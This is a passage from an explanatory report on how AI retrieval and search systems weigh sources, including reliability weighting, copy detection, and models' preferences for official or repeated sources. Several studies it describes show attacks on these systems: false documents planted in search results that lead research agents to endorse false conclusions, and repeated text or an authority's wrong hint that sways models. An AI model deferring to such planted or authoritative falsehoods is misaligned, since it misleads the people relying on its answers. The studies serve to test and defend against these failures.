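A signing certificate is weaker evidence than any of these, because the issuer has at most checked a name or a product, not what the signer knows. Preferring signed pages on that basis alone would be credentialism unless the AI system's designers could show that signers are more accurate. A missing signature is also little reason to doubt a claim where most honest sources have no practical way to sign.

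### How often workplace reports hold up

The largest body of data on anonymous reports comes from companies that run whistleblowing hotlines. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation substantiated 44% of its reports, meaning its investigators found support for them. According to Littler, an employment law firm, NAVEX's previous edition found that about 52% of reports in the United States were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, gives 56% for its own cases.

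NAVEX finds that reports made through web forms are more likely than others to be anonymous, yet still have strong substantiation rates. This is only indirect evidence, because it compares channels rather than named and anonymous reporters. The overall substantiation rate also suggests that anonymous reports can't be mostly worthless. If half of all reports are anonymous and 44% of all reports are substantiated, investigators would have to substantiate 88% of named reports if they substantiated no anonymous ones. This is a rough check, because 44% is a median across organisations and the share of anonymous reports comes from a different year.

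A substantiation rate doesn't measure how often reports are true. Investigators may fail to confirm a true anonymous report because they can't ask its author follow-up questions, although NAVEX says that follow-up with anonymous reporters reached a five-year high in 2025. The organisation under suspicion also usually conducts the investigation. Organisations substantiated 83% of reports of imminent threats to people, animals or property, but only 16% of reports of retaliation against people who had spoken up. Retaliation may be harder to prove, or employers may be reluctant to find themselves at fault, and the figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

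The NAVEX sample is also limited to customers that received at least ten reports in the year (Morrison, 2026, *Benchmarking*). Many reports concern incivility between colleagues, and most reach an employer who can check them against internal records. The 44% is therefore unsuitable for judging an unsigned document on a public website.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) examines 2,402 cases in 143 countries in which people defrauded their own employers. A tip led to detection in 43% of them, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). The share was also 43% in the association's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), more than three times that of the next most common detection method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips in the latest data, customers 21% and vendors 11%, according to the accounting firm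 Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* (2026).

These figures are good evidence that insiders notice things auditors miss. They don't show how far to trust a tip, because the study only covers frauds that were uncovered and then investigated by a certified examiner. It leaves out false tips about innocent people and frauds that nobody found. The 43% includes both named and anonymous tips. Employers also have a strong reason to pursue someone who is stealing from them, but may be less eager to follow up a tip that they are polluting a river.

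### Judging a source by whether you agree with it

People who know nothing about a source often judge it by how plausible its claims sound. If a distant acquaintance says that vaccines cause autism, most people think less of the acquaintance and barely change their minds about vaccines. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) examines two mathematical models of this habit and finds serious problems with both.

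The first model, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, assumes that a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Let *h* be the listener's probability that the claim is true, *r* the probability that the source is reliable, and *a* the chance that a random source would make this claim, normally 0.5. After hearing the claim, the listener's new trust in the source is

*r*′ = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

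Suppose the resident has no idea whether to trust either side, so *r* is 0.5 for both, and still starts with a 2% probability that the company falsified its tests. If the resident hears only the insider's accusation, trust in the insider falls from 50% to about 4%. If the resident hears only the company's denial, trust in the company rises to 66%. Trust changes before anyone has checked either claim, because the resident already thought the accusation was unlikely and the denial likely.

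It is somewhat reasonable for the resident to trust the insider less after an unlikely accusation, since unlikely claims are wrong more often. But using that lowered trust to judge what the insider says next causes an error. In this model, the first accusation has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the same insider repeats it in a second document, the resident gives the repetition a ratio of only 1.08, for a combined ratio of about 3.2. Weighing both documents at once from the original starting point gives 5. The one-at-a-time result is lower because the resident has in effect counted the initial doubt twice. Merdes and colleagues show that updating one report at a time can give evidence too much or too little weight, and can make the final belief depend on the order in which reports arrive.

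The second model, by Erik Olsson, also allows for a source that systematically lies. The researchers simulated listeners using each model and gave each listener ten reports from a single source. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of 441 combinations of how reliable the source was and how often the claim was true. The listeners started with moderate trust in the source, about 67%. For comparison, another simulated listener kept its trust fixed at that level.

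The listeners who adjusted their trust did hardly any better than the one who didn't. They also failed to recognise consistent liars. Someone who begins by mildly trusting a liar comes to believe the first few lies. Each later lie then agrees with what the person already believes, so their trust in the liar grows. Olsson's model failed in this way too, even though it can in principle represent a liar.

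Olsson's model estimated reliability better when the listeners were told how often the claim was generally true, but its beliefs about the claim improved less. When the claim was almost always true or almost always false, the listeners relied so heavily on their expectations that they virtually ignored the reports. In those cases, if the source was highly reliable, Olsson's model did worse than the listener whose trust never changed. A truthful insider reporting a rare kind of fraud is in this position.

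People do seem to reason somewhat like this. Merdes and colleagues cite experiments including *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), which studied how the content of a message affects trust in its source. People's initial trust in different sources also matters. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* (Henderson and Gebharter) shows mathematically that two people who see the same evidence can move further apart merely because they began with different views of who was reliable. If one resident starts out trusting the company and a neighbour starts out trusting leakers, more documents could deepen their disagreement.

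The alternative is to check a source's past claims against what turned out to be true, as doctors can check pregnancy test results against later pregnancies. This avoids the circularity, but it requires a series of claims that somebody has established as true or false. Newspapers and companies publish for years, which leaves a record from which an algorithm can estimate their reliability, whereas a safety manager may leak only one memo.

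## Does weighting sources by reliability make AI answers more accurate?

Weighting sources by reliability can make AI answers more accurate, depending on where a system applies the weight and how it estimates reliability. Several methods estimate reliability from how often a source agrees with the others. In tests this works well against scattered liars, but it would penalize a truthful insider whom every newspaper contradicts.

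### Filtering, ranking and reading

A system can use a reliability estimate to filter out documents, reorder them, or inform the model as it reads them. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared all three in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. They took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and collected the top ten Google results. GPT-4 found both supporting and refuting pages for 611 of the claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of these.

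The researchers got their information about sources from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. In the filtering version, they dropped documents from low-rated outlets. In the ranking version, they added a credibility bonus to each paragraph's relevance score, like the signature bonus λ · *s*(*d*) described earlier. In the reading version, they left the ranking unchanged and put a description of the outlet next to each paragraph. The table gives the percentage of the 611 questions that three open models answered correctly.

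| Use of source information | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Filtering | 71.5 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Ranking, with a graded credibility score | 67.8 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Ranking, with credibility as 0 or 1 | 68.1 | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| Reading | 73.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

Filtering made almost no difference. When the researchers filled gaps in the ratings with AI-written descriptions, Llama's accuracy fell by about four points. Ranking by credibility made all three models worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that the most credible outlet often doesn't have the most useful paragraph. The models read only five paragraphs, so ranking a reputable but vague article higher could push out the one that answered the question.

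Describing the source at the reading stage helped all three models, but only by one to two points. Asking Llama to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 77.6% without any source information, and adding the descriptions raised it only to 78.1%. The correct answer was "no" for about 80% of the questions, so a program that always answered "no" would have matched or beaten nearly every figure in the table. On a measure that gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, the descriptions still improved Llama's and Mistral's scores by about two points. These models are about two years old, and newer ones may make better use of source descriptions.

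The approach that worked best in the study still lets the model read the leaked memo, which is mildly encouraging.

### Scoring sources by type

Nobody has rated most websites individually, so some systems go by the type of source instead. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a fixed number for its type:

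score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × λ(*s*)

They set λ by judgment: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for governments, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They tested the method with ten questions on 120 health documents, ten of which made false or misleading medical claims. The proportion of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72.

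This apparently large improvement came from an easy test. The researchers had labelled every false document as AI-generated or user-generated, so the metadata identified the low-credibility sources. Real forgers would try to hide the origin of their documents. When the researchers gave false documents more respectable labels, the method was less effective at suppressing them.

Even with honest labels, the method removed few false documents. The average number in the top five fell only from 1.6 to 1.4 (from 0.32 to 0.28 as a share), and it rose for two of the ten questions. The average number of relevant documents rose by 1.2, but "relevant" meant that a document was on the right topic, not that it was true. Knowing that a document comes from a government doesn't tell you whether it is about vaccines, so much of this gain probably reflects which types of source happened to cover the chosen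 topics. The researchers call the results exploratory.

In the earlier ranking example, these numbers would put the memo far below the five pages that repeat the denial. If the pages counted as established news and the memo as unknown, the pages' scores would fall to between 0.54 and 0.59, and the memo's would fall from 0.80 to 0.28. Even with a perfect relevance score of 1, the memo would reach only 0.35.

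In other designs, the results depend heavily on the weights chosen. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a system that ranks an AI agent's stored memories partly by how trustworthy a channel they arrived through. As shipped, the trust term was too small to have any effect. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), the trust score is 45% provenance, 35% consistency with the other documents and 20% relevance, and the system drops anything below 0.35. A document from an approved source gets at least 0.45 from provenance alone, so the system never drops it, even if it is irrelevant and contradicts all the other documents. A document from an unknown source gets 0.225 from provenance and must reach 0.35 mostly by agreeing with other documents.

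### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

A system can also try to work out reliability from the documents themselves. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, adapted a method that researchers had developed for combining answers from crowdsourced workers. Its appeal is that nobody has to check facts by hand. It works as follows:

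1. Ask a model a set of test questions, making it answer each one separately from each source's documents. If a source has nothing relevant, record "I don't know".
2. Give every source a weight of 1. For each question, accept the answer with the most total weight behind it.
3. Score each source *i* by how often it agreed with the accepted answers: *ŵᵢ* = (answers that match) / (questions that the source answered).
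4. Rescale the score to get a new weight, *vᵢ* = *Nŵᵢ* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. Return to the vote with these weights, and repeat until they settle.

The system then answers a new question by weighted vote. If *ŷᵢ* is the answer that source *i* supports, it chooses

*ŷ* = the answer *u* with the largest total of *vᵢ* over all sources where *ŷᵢ* = *u*

In the rescaling, *N* is the largest number of different answers the sources could give. A source that guessed among *N* answers would be right 1/*N* of the time and get a weight of zero. With nine sources, *N* is 9, so a source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that is right 10% of the time gets −0.1.

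Hwang and colleagues tested the method on artificial sources that they filled with true or false documents. The hardest test had nine sources, some of which gave true information 90% of the time and the others only 10%. The table shows how often a small Llama model answered correctly on one set of general-knowledge questions.

| Method | 1 unreliable source | 5 unreliable | 7 unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
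| Ordinary retrieval | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Simple majority vote | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Vote with estimated weights | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Vote with true reliabilities | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The estimated weights did almost as well as the true ones, even when seven of the nine sources were mostly false. This is surprising for a method based on agreement, and it depends on how the researchers built the sources. They generated each source independently and picked each false answer at random from nine wrong options. Any two false answers therefore rarely matched, while reliable sources kept agreeing.

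The experiments did not test what happens when sources copy each other. If the seven unreliable sources had all copied one liar, they would have outvoted the two honest sources in the first round. The method would then have rated the seven as reliable and given them more influence in the next round.

The researchers also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News. For two politicians, the method estimated that 17.5% and 53.9% of their claims were true, compared with 16.5% and 60.6% according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For an X account that posts breaking news, it estimated 66.0%, when the true figure was 73.8%. The method was also less accurate on the account's individual posts than on the politicians' claims, because few other reports covered such recent events. The same problem applies to a leak that nobody else has reported yet.

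### Feedback and agreement in later systems

Feedback on finished answers is another way to learn which sources to trust. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested it in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*. Each source behind an answer gains reliability in proportion to its contribution if a user says the answer was correct, and loses the same amount if it was wrong. In a simulation with six sources of differing quality, this method performed 10.7% better than a system that treated them all alike.

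User feedback can correct a mistaken majority, which cross-checking alone can't do, but only if the user knows the right answer. The resident downstream is asking about the spill because they don't know. If users mark answers as correct when they only sound plausible, the system will give more weight to sources that sound plausible.

A single reliability score per source is also crude. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) contrasts the method of Hwang and colleagues with one that learns how reliable each source is for a particular kind of question. This matters for insiders because a safety manager may be an excellent source on the plant's valves but a poor one on its finances.

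*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that combines trust scores with relevance to choose documents, then shows the scores to the model with an instruction to rely more on high-scoring documents. A source mistakenly given a low score early on would therefore be at a disadvantage at both stages.

Other systems look for documents that an attacker has planted. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer the question from each document separately, and uses a second model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It then keeps the largest set of documents with no contradictions. It treats a high search ranking as a sign of reliability, but only uses it to choose between sets of equal size.

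The five pages repeating the denial agree with one another, and the memo contradicts all five, so the five pages form the largest consistent set. The system therefore discards the memo before the model writes its answer, even if the memo was the top search result.

Similar defences share this weakness. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter removes every planted document under certain conditions, including that honest documents form the majority. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) groups retrieved documents by similarity and keeps the largest group. An optional check can also remove documents that strongly contradict what the model already believes, unless there is evidence of a genuine change.

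These filters work against the attacks they were designed for. On one set of questions, the default version of *TRIS* cut the share of planted answers that the model repeated from 67% to 3% and kept accuracy within two points of its level without an attack. Operators of public chatbots have good reason to want this protection. But a filter that checks only whether sources agree can't distinguish a truthful insider's claim from a planted lie.

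### Four outlets against one insider

An invented example shows how Hwang and colleagues' method would treat such an insider. Suppose four news outlets reprint one agency's reports about the chemical company, while an insider publishes separately under a pseudonym. All five sources answer ten test questions. The insider agrees with the outlets on eight and is right on the two where they disagree.

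The outlets win every vote, so they score 10/10, and the insider scores 8/10. With *N* = 5, each outlet gets a weight of 5 × 1 − 1 = 4 and the insider gets 5 × 0.8 − 1 = 3. Repeating the procedure changes nothing, because the outlets win the same votes again. In a new dispute, they outvote the insider 16 to 3.

Now suppose somebody checks the answers against inspection records and finds that the outlets are 80% accurate and the insider 100%, so their weights should be 3 and 4. The four outlets still win by 12 to 4, because the method counts the agency's report four times. The insider wins only if the system also treats the four outlets as one source.

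| Weights based on | Outlets counted as four voices | Outlets counted as one voice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | Outlets win 16 to 3 | Outlets win 4 to 3 |
| True accuracy | Outlets win 12 to 4 | Insider wins 4 to 3 |

Both corrections are necessary here. The table uses the five-source weights throughout, but recalculating the last case with *N* = 2 gives the insider 1 and the outlets 0.6, so the insider still wins.

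In practice, the insider might not get a vote. To reduce computation, the method uses only the highest-weighted sources with relevant information. Hwang and colleagues normally used four, and the outlets would fill all four places.

A lone dissenter is often wrong. If the insider had been mistaken about both questions, the votes and weights would have been the same, and the method would have been right to favor the outlets. The method can't distinguish these cases without outside evidence. The safety manager with a single memo is in an even weaker position. If the memo answers none of the test questions, the manager's score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the formula can't assign a weight.

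### Counting copies once

Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since the sample left out many originals and reprints. Of 150 matched pairs they examined, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, 8 reproduced a press release and one was an aggregator's copy. The other 27 were false matches, mostly due to shared boilerplate such as login pages.

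Language models can mistake these copies for confirmation. Metales and colleagues invented people, made false claims about them, and asked models whether the claims were true. The model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when given one news report as evidence, and 90% when given three identical reports from different outlets. For Llama 3.2, a smaller model, the figure rose from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, so copies could raise its figure by at most 7 percentage points.

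Telling a model that reports are copies doesn't reliably solve the problem. When the researchers added a note that all three reports were reprints of one wire story, it had little effect on phi4 and Llama 3.2. The note made Gemini 2.5 Pro too skeptical. It accepted none of the false claims, compared with 64% after one report and no note, but it also rejected the true claims. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) also reports that an instruction about copies can lead a model to give less weight to evidence that isn't a copy.

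Removing the copies before the model reads them is more effective. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles, grouped the articles that seemed to be copies, and showed the model only one from each group. When the false claims were in AI-rewritten articles, phi4's acceptance of them fell from 67% to 14%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of false claims fell by about as much, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too.

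The difficulty is recognising the copies. A standard text comparison found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that an AI model had reworded. A test that looks for new names, numbers and quotations found 91% of the rewrites by phi4, but only 17% of real articles from a shared source, since journalists usually add details of their own. Missing even one copy can matter. If a detector catches each of ten reprints with a probability of 0.92, and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through as an apparently separate source is

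1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

In the test with real articles, the misses clustered in a few groups, which made the defence stronger than this calculation suggests. But the defence did not protect against two sources that coordinated a lie without copying each other.

Database researchers worked on this problem long before AI chatbots became popular. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) proposed jointly estimating the truth, each source's accuracy and the copying between sources, using each estimate to improve the others. The main sign of copying is shared mistakes, because independent sources seldom make the same error. *Data Fusion* (2015) reports a case study in which accounting for copying significantly improved accuracy. But *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that this sign disappears when sources copy from a good source, which makes few mistakes.

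In the insider example, the four outlets share two mistakes. An algorithm that begins with a majority vote would treat these as correct answers and miss the clue that the outlets may share a source. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that if the same visible text could have come from one origin or several, no method can always tell which from the text alone.

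A system should still give independent confirmation its full weight. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) tested a program that combined 16 reports as if they were independent, and varied how many separate origins they had. The program was overconfident when reports shared origins, but the penalty for assuming independence disappeared when each report had its own. If three employees at the plant had independently described the spill, counting their accounts as one would discard good evidence.

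Information about where a report came from can settle questions that its text leaves open. Metales and colleagues recommend using the clues journalists use, such as agency credits, ownership and the time of publication. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) adapts an Islamic scholarly tradition of judging a report by the chain of people who passed it on. Its system counts reports as corroborating each other only when their chains are separate, and it correctly counted no corroboration in a test where two sources had the same origin.

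If the agency signed its report and each outlet's signed provenance record pointed back to it, a retrieval system could recognise the four articles as one source. But if the system added a bonus for signatures to all four articles, it would give the same report extra weight four times.

### Has anyone tested signatures as the weight?

A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers posted since 2025 found no study that gave documents more weight for being signed and measured whether this made answers more accurate. Such a study may exist elsewhere.

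The closest match was *TrustRAG* (2026), which describes a system that ranks documents using cryptographically verified credibility scores. A committee sets the scores, and the cryptography shows that nobody has tampered with them. Lu and colleagues also use cryptography, giving every data owner a key pair, but they base a source's reliability on feedback on answers. Both systems use cryptography to protect reliability judgments made on other grounds.

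The studies of source weighting suggest that reliability estimates help when they reflect how often a source has been right and when sources make their mistakes independently. None of the studies measured whether publishers who sign are right more often than those who don't, so they aren't evidence for giving signed sources more weight.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves formally that a signature alone can't establish whether a statement is true. Signers might still be more accurate on average, perhaps because careful publishers adopt signing first. That advantage could disappear once careless publishers sign too.

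A study could test this by collecting questions with known answers, comparing the accuracy of signed and unsigned pages, and then trying different bonuses for signed pages. It would need to include questions on which an unsigned minority was right, since an average over ordinary questions could hide lower accuracy on these questions.

There is better evidence for using signatures to make sure that a source's track record is applied only to its own material. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a source changes how much weight models give to a message, even when nothing shows that the message came from that source. A forger could similarly exploit the type-based ranking of Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon by labeling a document as peer-reviewed. If a system checked signatures before applying a publisher's reliability score, an impostor couldn't benefit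 from that publisher's reputation.

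## How do AI models already treat official, popular and unattributed sources?

AI models already treat a claim differently depending on who is said to have made it, so a signature bonus would come on top of these existing preferences. In experiments, open models side with a government agency over a newspaper, a newspaper over an individual, and almost anyone over an unnamed source. They often switch to the less trusted source if its text appears twice. Live search products cite a few outlets very heavily, and their choice of sources can change within a week without notice.

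### Conflicting facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They invented both the facts and the sources so that they could measure reactions to types of source, not to particular outlets. They produced 7,440 pairs of descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities. The descriptions in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each was attributed to a made-up source: a government agency, a local newspaper, a named person, or a social media user with a random username. The model had to choose between the two versions, which were equally plausible, so the source was the only relevant difference.

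Models sometimes lean towards an answer for irrelevant reasons, such as its place in the list. The researchers therefore compared each model with itself:

preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Here A is the answer that the first source supports. Suppose one description of a woman says she was born in 1971 and another says 1974. A model gives 1971 a probability of 52% when the descriptions are unlabelled, and 70% when a civil registry supports 1971 and a social media user supports 1974. The model's preference for the registry is then 18 percentage points. The researchers averaged this figure over all the pairs and showed each pair in both orders.

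Every model preferred information with a named source to information labelled "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals, and they ranked named people and social media users about equally. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models also favored popular sources, meaning newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

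Most models still picked a side when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", although nothing in the prompt could settle the question. A model's answer about which source is more credible also doesn't reliably predict how it will behave. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was the reverse of the one it had shown when choosing between facts.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, the largest has 72 billion parameters, and they had to answer without reasoning first. Today's leading systems may behave differently. A chatbot that shared these preferences would favour an environment agency's statement over the leaked memo, even if the agency had never inspected the plant. Because the models prefer any named source, a note such as "signature valid, signer: the company", which is meant to inform the model, might make a passage more persuasive just by including a name.

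### Repeated text can outweigh a better source

Schuster and colleagues then showed the models the government's version once and the version from a social media user, the less trusted source, twice under the same username. The repetition added no evidence, but it moved the models' preferences by an average of 30 points, and all 13 models now sided with the user. Two copies from different users had a similar effect, at 34 points.

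When the researchers put both usernames above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points and the models still sided with the government. The models apparently responded to repeated text and took little notice of how many people stood behind it. The resident downstream needs nearly the opposite, with independent reports counted separately and copies counted once.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers therefore retrained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. They kept a frozen copy as a "teacher" and trained a "student" to match it by minimising

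loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, text once ‖ student, text once) + 0.8 × D(teacher, text once ‖ student, text repeated)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences in place. The second penalizes it for giving a different answer just because a passage appears again.

When the model had to choose between a government source and a social media user, the retraining and an instruction to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7, but raised the preference for the government from 3 points to 9. The method therefore made the model harder to manipulate by repeating a claim, but somewhat more deferential to officials. The researchers didn't test it on larger models or realistic web pages.

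They also don't recommend the ranking as a standard. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that people institutions marginalise can be more credible than the official account.

### Research agents and false reports

People now use AI to investigate questions in ways that differ greatly from choosing between two short tables. A deep research agent, for example, searches the web in several rounds, keeps notes and writes a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how such agents handle a false document that looks credible.

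The researchers had an AI model devise a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, then checked by hand against authoritative sources that every conclusion was false. The model also wrote documents supporting these conclusions, which varied in the standing of the institution that supposedly issued them and in format (research paper, news article, blog or social media post). The researchers slipped these documents into the search results of two open-source agents, each running on three different models. They also uploaded documents to Google's Gemini Deep Research, which could still search the web. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

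Without the planted documents, none of the open-source agents reached the false conclusions. A single planted document raised the average failure rate to 54.7%. The table gives the rates with three planted documents per task.

| Institution and format | Open-source agents, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High authority, research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority, research paper | 57.7% | 46% |
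| Low authority, research paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High authority, blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| High authority, news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High authority, social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

Format mattered more than authority for the open-source agents. Changing a paper into a post cut their failure rate by 23.5 points, while changing the institution from high to low authority cut it by 14.8. Authority mattered more for Gemini, with a gap of 46 points compared with 26 for format. The open-source agents' weakness is easier to exploit because a forger can imitate a paper's layout in seconds. Gemini's pattern would protect it against forgers who can't claim a respected institution's name, but a truthful report from an obscure group might also fare badly, though the study did not include one.

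A signature check could expose the misuse of a real institution's name, as with the false confession described earlier, but it would not catch a forger who invented an official-sounding institution and gave it its own key.

The agents' underlying models could spot the fakes. Five models with search access, including all three that later powered the open-source agents, had classified every document as misleading when they examined it by itself. The agents failed during the longer task. The failure rate was 85.5% when a false document arrived just before the agent wrote its report and 40.5% when it arrived at the start, which gave the agent more time to find something better.

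A document's position among the search results hardly mattered. Failure rates were 66.2% when the false documents came first and 64.5% when they came last. In the earlier ranking example, a signature bonus pushed the memo from first place to sixth. That drop may matter little if an agent reads ten results instead of five.

The researchers also told one of the agents to treat its findings as unverified until corroborated, and to qualify or leave out weakly supported claims. Its failure rates fell from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. The memo is also uncorroborated, so this instruction could lead an agent to leave it out, although qualifying the claim would serve the resident better.

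### Why prestige sometimes makes no difference

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It introduced AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that each attribute a true or false claim about general knowledge, science, law or medicine to a real or invented publication. The seven models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini. Adding any citation, real or invented, raised every model's average error rate, but the publication's prestige made little difference. Error rates differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points across four tiers, from obscure to elite, and didn't rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model.

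Attaching an invented citation to a true claim caused the worst errors, raising error rates by 3 to 22 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5, errors on true claims rose from 32% to 47%, while errors on false claims fell by 6.5 points. The citation seems to have made this model more likely to reject any claim it accompanied. In the Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, invented citations increased errors on both true and false claims.

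Some suspicion was reasonable because half the citations came from the wrong field. A reader might well hesitate over a medical claim that cites a law journal.

Two differences could explain why this study's results don't match the others. All its sources were publications, a much narrower range than one running from a government agency to a random username. Its measure could also hide an effect of prestige. If a famous journal made a model more likely to agree with every claim, the model would make more errors on false claims and fewer on true ones, and the two changes could cancel out in the average. Zhu and colleagues counted only agreement with false conclusions, so their measure didn't have this problem.

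The content also differed, since a citation in AuthorityBench was just an author, a publication and a year, whereas the research agents read whole documents. An AI model wrote a separate document for each institution and format, so the papers may have contained more persuasive detail than the posts. Part of the apparent preference for a format may be a response to that extra detail.

What a model learned in training probably also matters. It may have learned whether a general science claim is true, but it can't have learned a fictional woman's date of birth. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, give some support to this explanation. They asked four models how far they agreed with 12 health claims, then presented a counter-claim. Its supposed source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and its evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomized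 trial. The models' agreement changed little for clearly false claims, and more for claims that exaggerated something real or stated a reasonable point too absolutely. When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source alone produced a larger shift.

Their measure makes the models look steadier than they may be. It divides the change of opinion by authority times evidence, each scored from 1 to 4:

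trust elasticity = steps moved towards the counter-claim / (authority × evidence)

A model that moves four steps on the seven-point scale after hearing from the World Health Organization about a large trial scores only 4/16 = 0.25. The averages for clearly false claims ranged from 0.02 to 0.26, so a score near zero doesn't always mean the model barely moved. However, the researchers report that no model reversed its position on these claims.

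When a model assesses a leaked memo about one plant, it has little prior knowledge or other evidence to rely on, so the name attached to the memo could have an unusually large influence.

### Inside a model that follows a wrong expert

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) examines the internals of three small models to see how an authority's opinion changes their answers. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams and added a line saying that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician thought a particular wrong answer was correct.

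Wrong hints lowered accuracy more when they came from a higher-ranking source. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's wrong hint cut accuracy to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma, while the identical hint from the first-year student had almost no effect.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give if it stopped at each one. With the physician's hint, the models' internal calculations resembled those without a hint until a fairly late layer. The probability of the correct answer then fell sharply, and the physician's answer became the more likely one.

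The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from a model's internal activity when there was no hint. In Gemma, these classifiers were right more than 90% of the time without a hint. On questions where the physician's hint changed the model's answer, they were right about 5% of the time after the critical layer, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the hint erases the correct answer.

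"Erases" may be too strong. Results far below chance suggest that the physician's answer replaced the correct one, but the underlying medical knowledge could still be present in the model. One of the paper's examples suggests that it is. Asked to reason step by step about a patient with diabetes, Gemma worked out the right chemistry and then chose the physician's option, which contradicted it. Reasoning therefore didn't reliably correct the answer, but it left a visible contradiction that a second check could catch.

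*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found the same gradient in 11 models. One reasoning model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, gained 38 points on medical questions when a physician endorsed the right answer and lost 36 when the physician endorsed a wrong one. It also became more confident in its errors. Some deference to physicians is useful if they are usually right. The danger is that the model gave so much weight to an assertion with no reasons attached.

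The studies differ on how easily developers could correct this. Mammen and colleagues made models less deferential by subtracting the average internal difference between expert-sounding and amateur-sounding answers. Joswin and colleagues averaged the internal changes that a physician's hint produced. This average could not recreate the hint's effect on new questions, although the change from each individual question usually could. They conclude that simple corrections of this kind won't work. However, they tested whether an average could produce deference, not whether subtracting one could reduce it, so both results may be right.

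### Which outlets AI search cites

In commercial products, a search system picks the pages before the model reads them, so experiments with invented sources can't show what happens there. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from real conversations between March and May 2025. About 9% were to news outlets.

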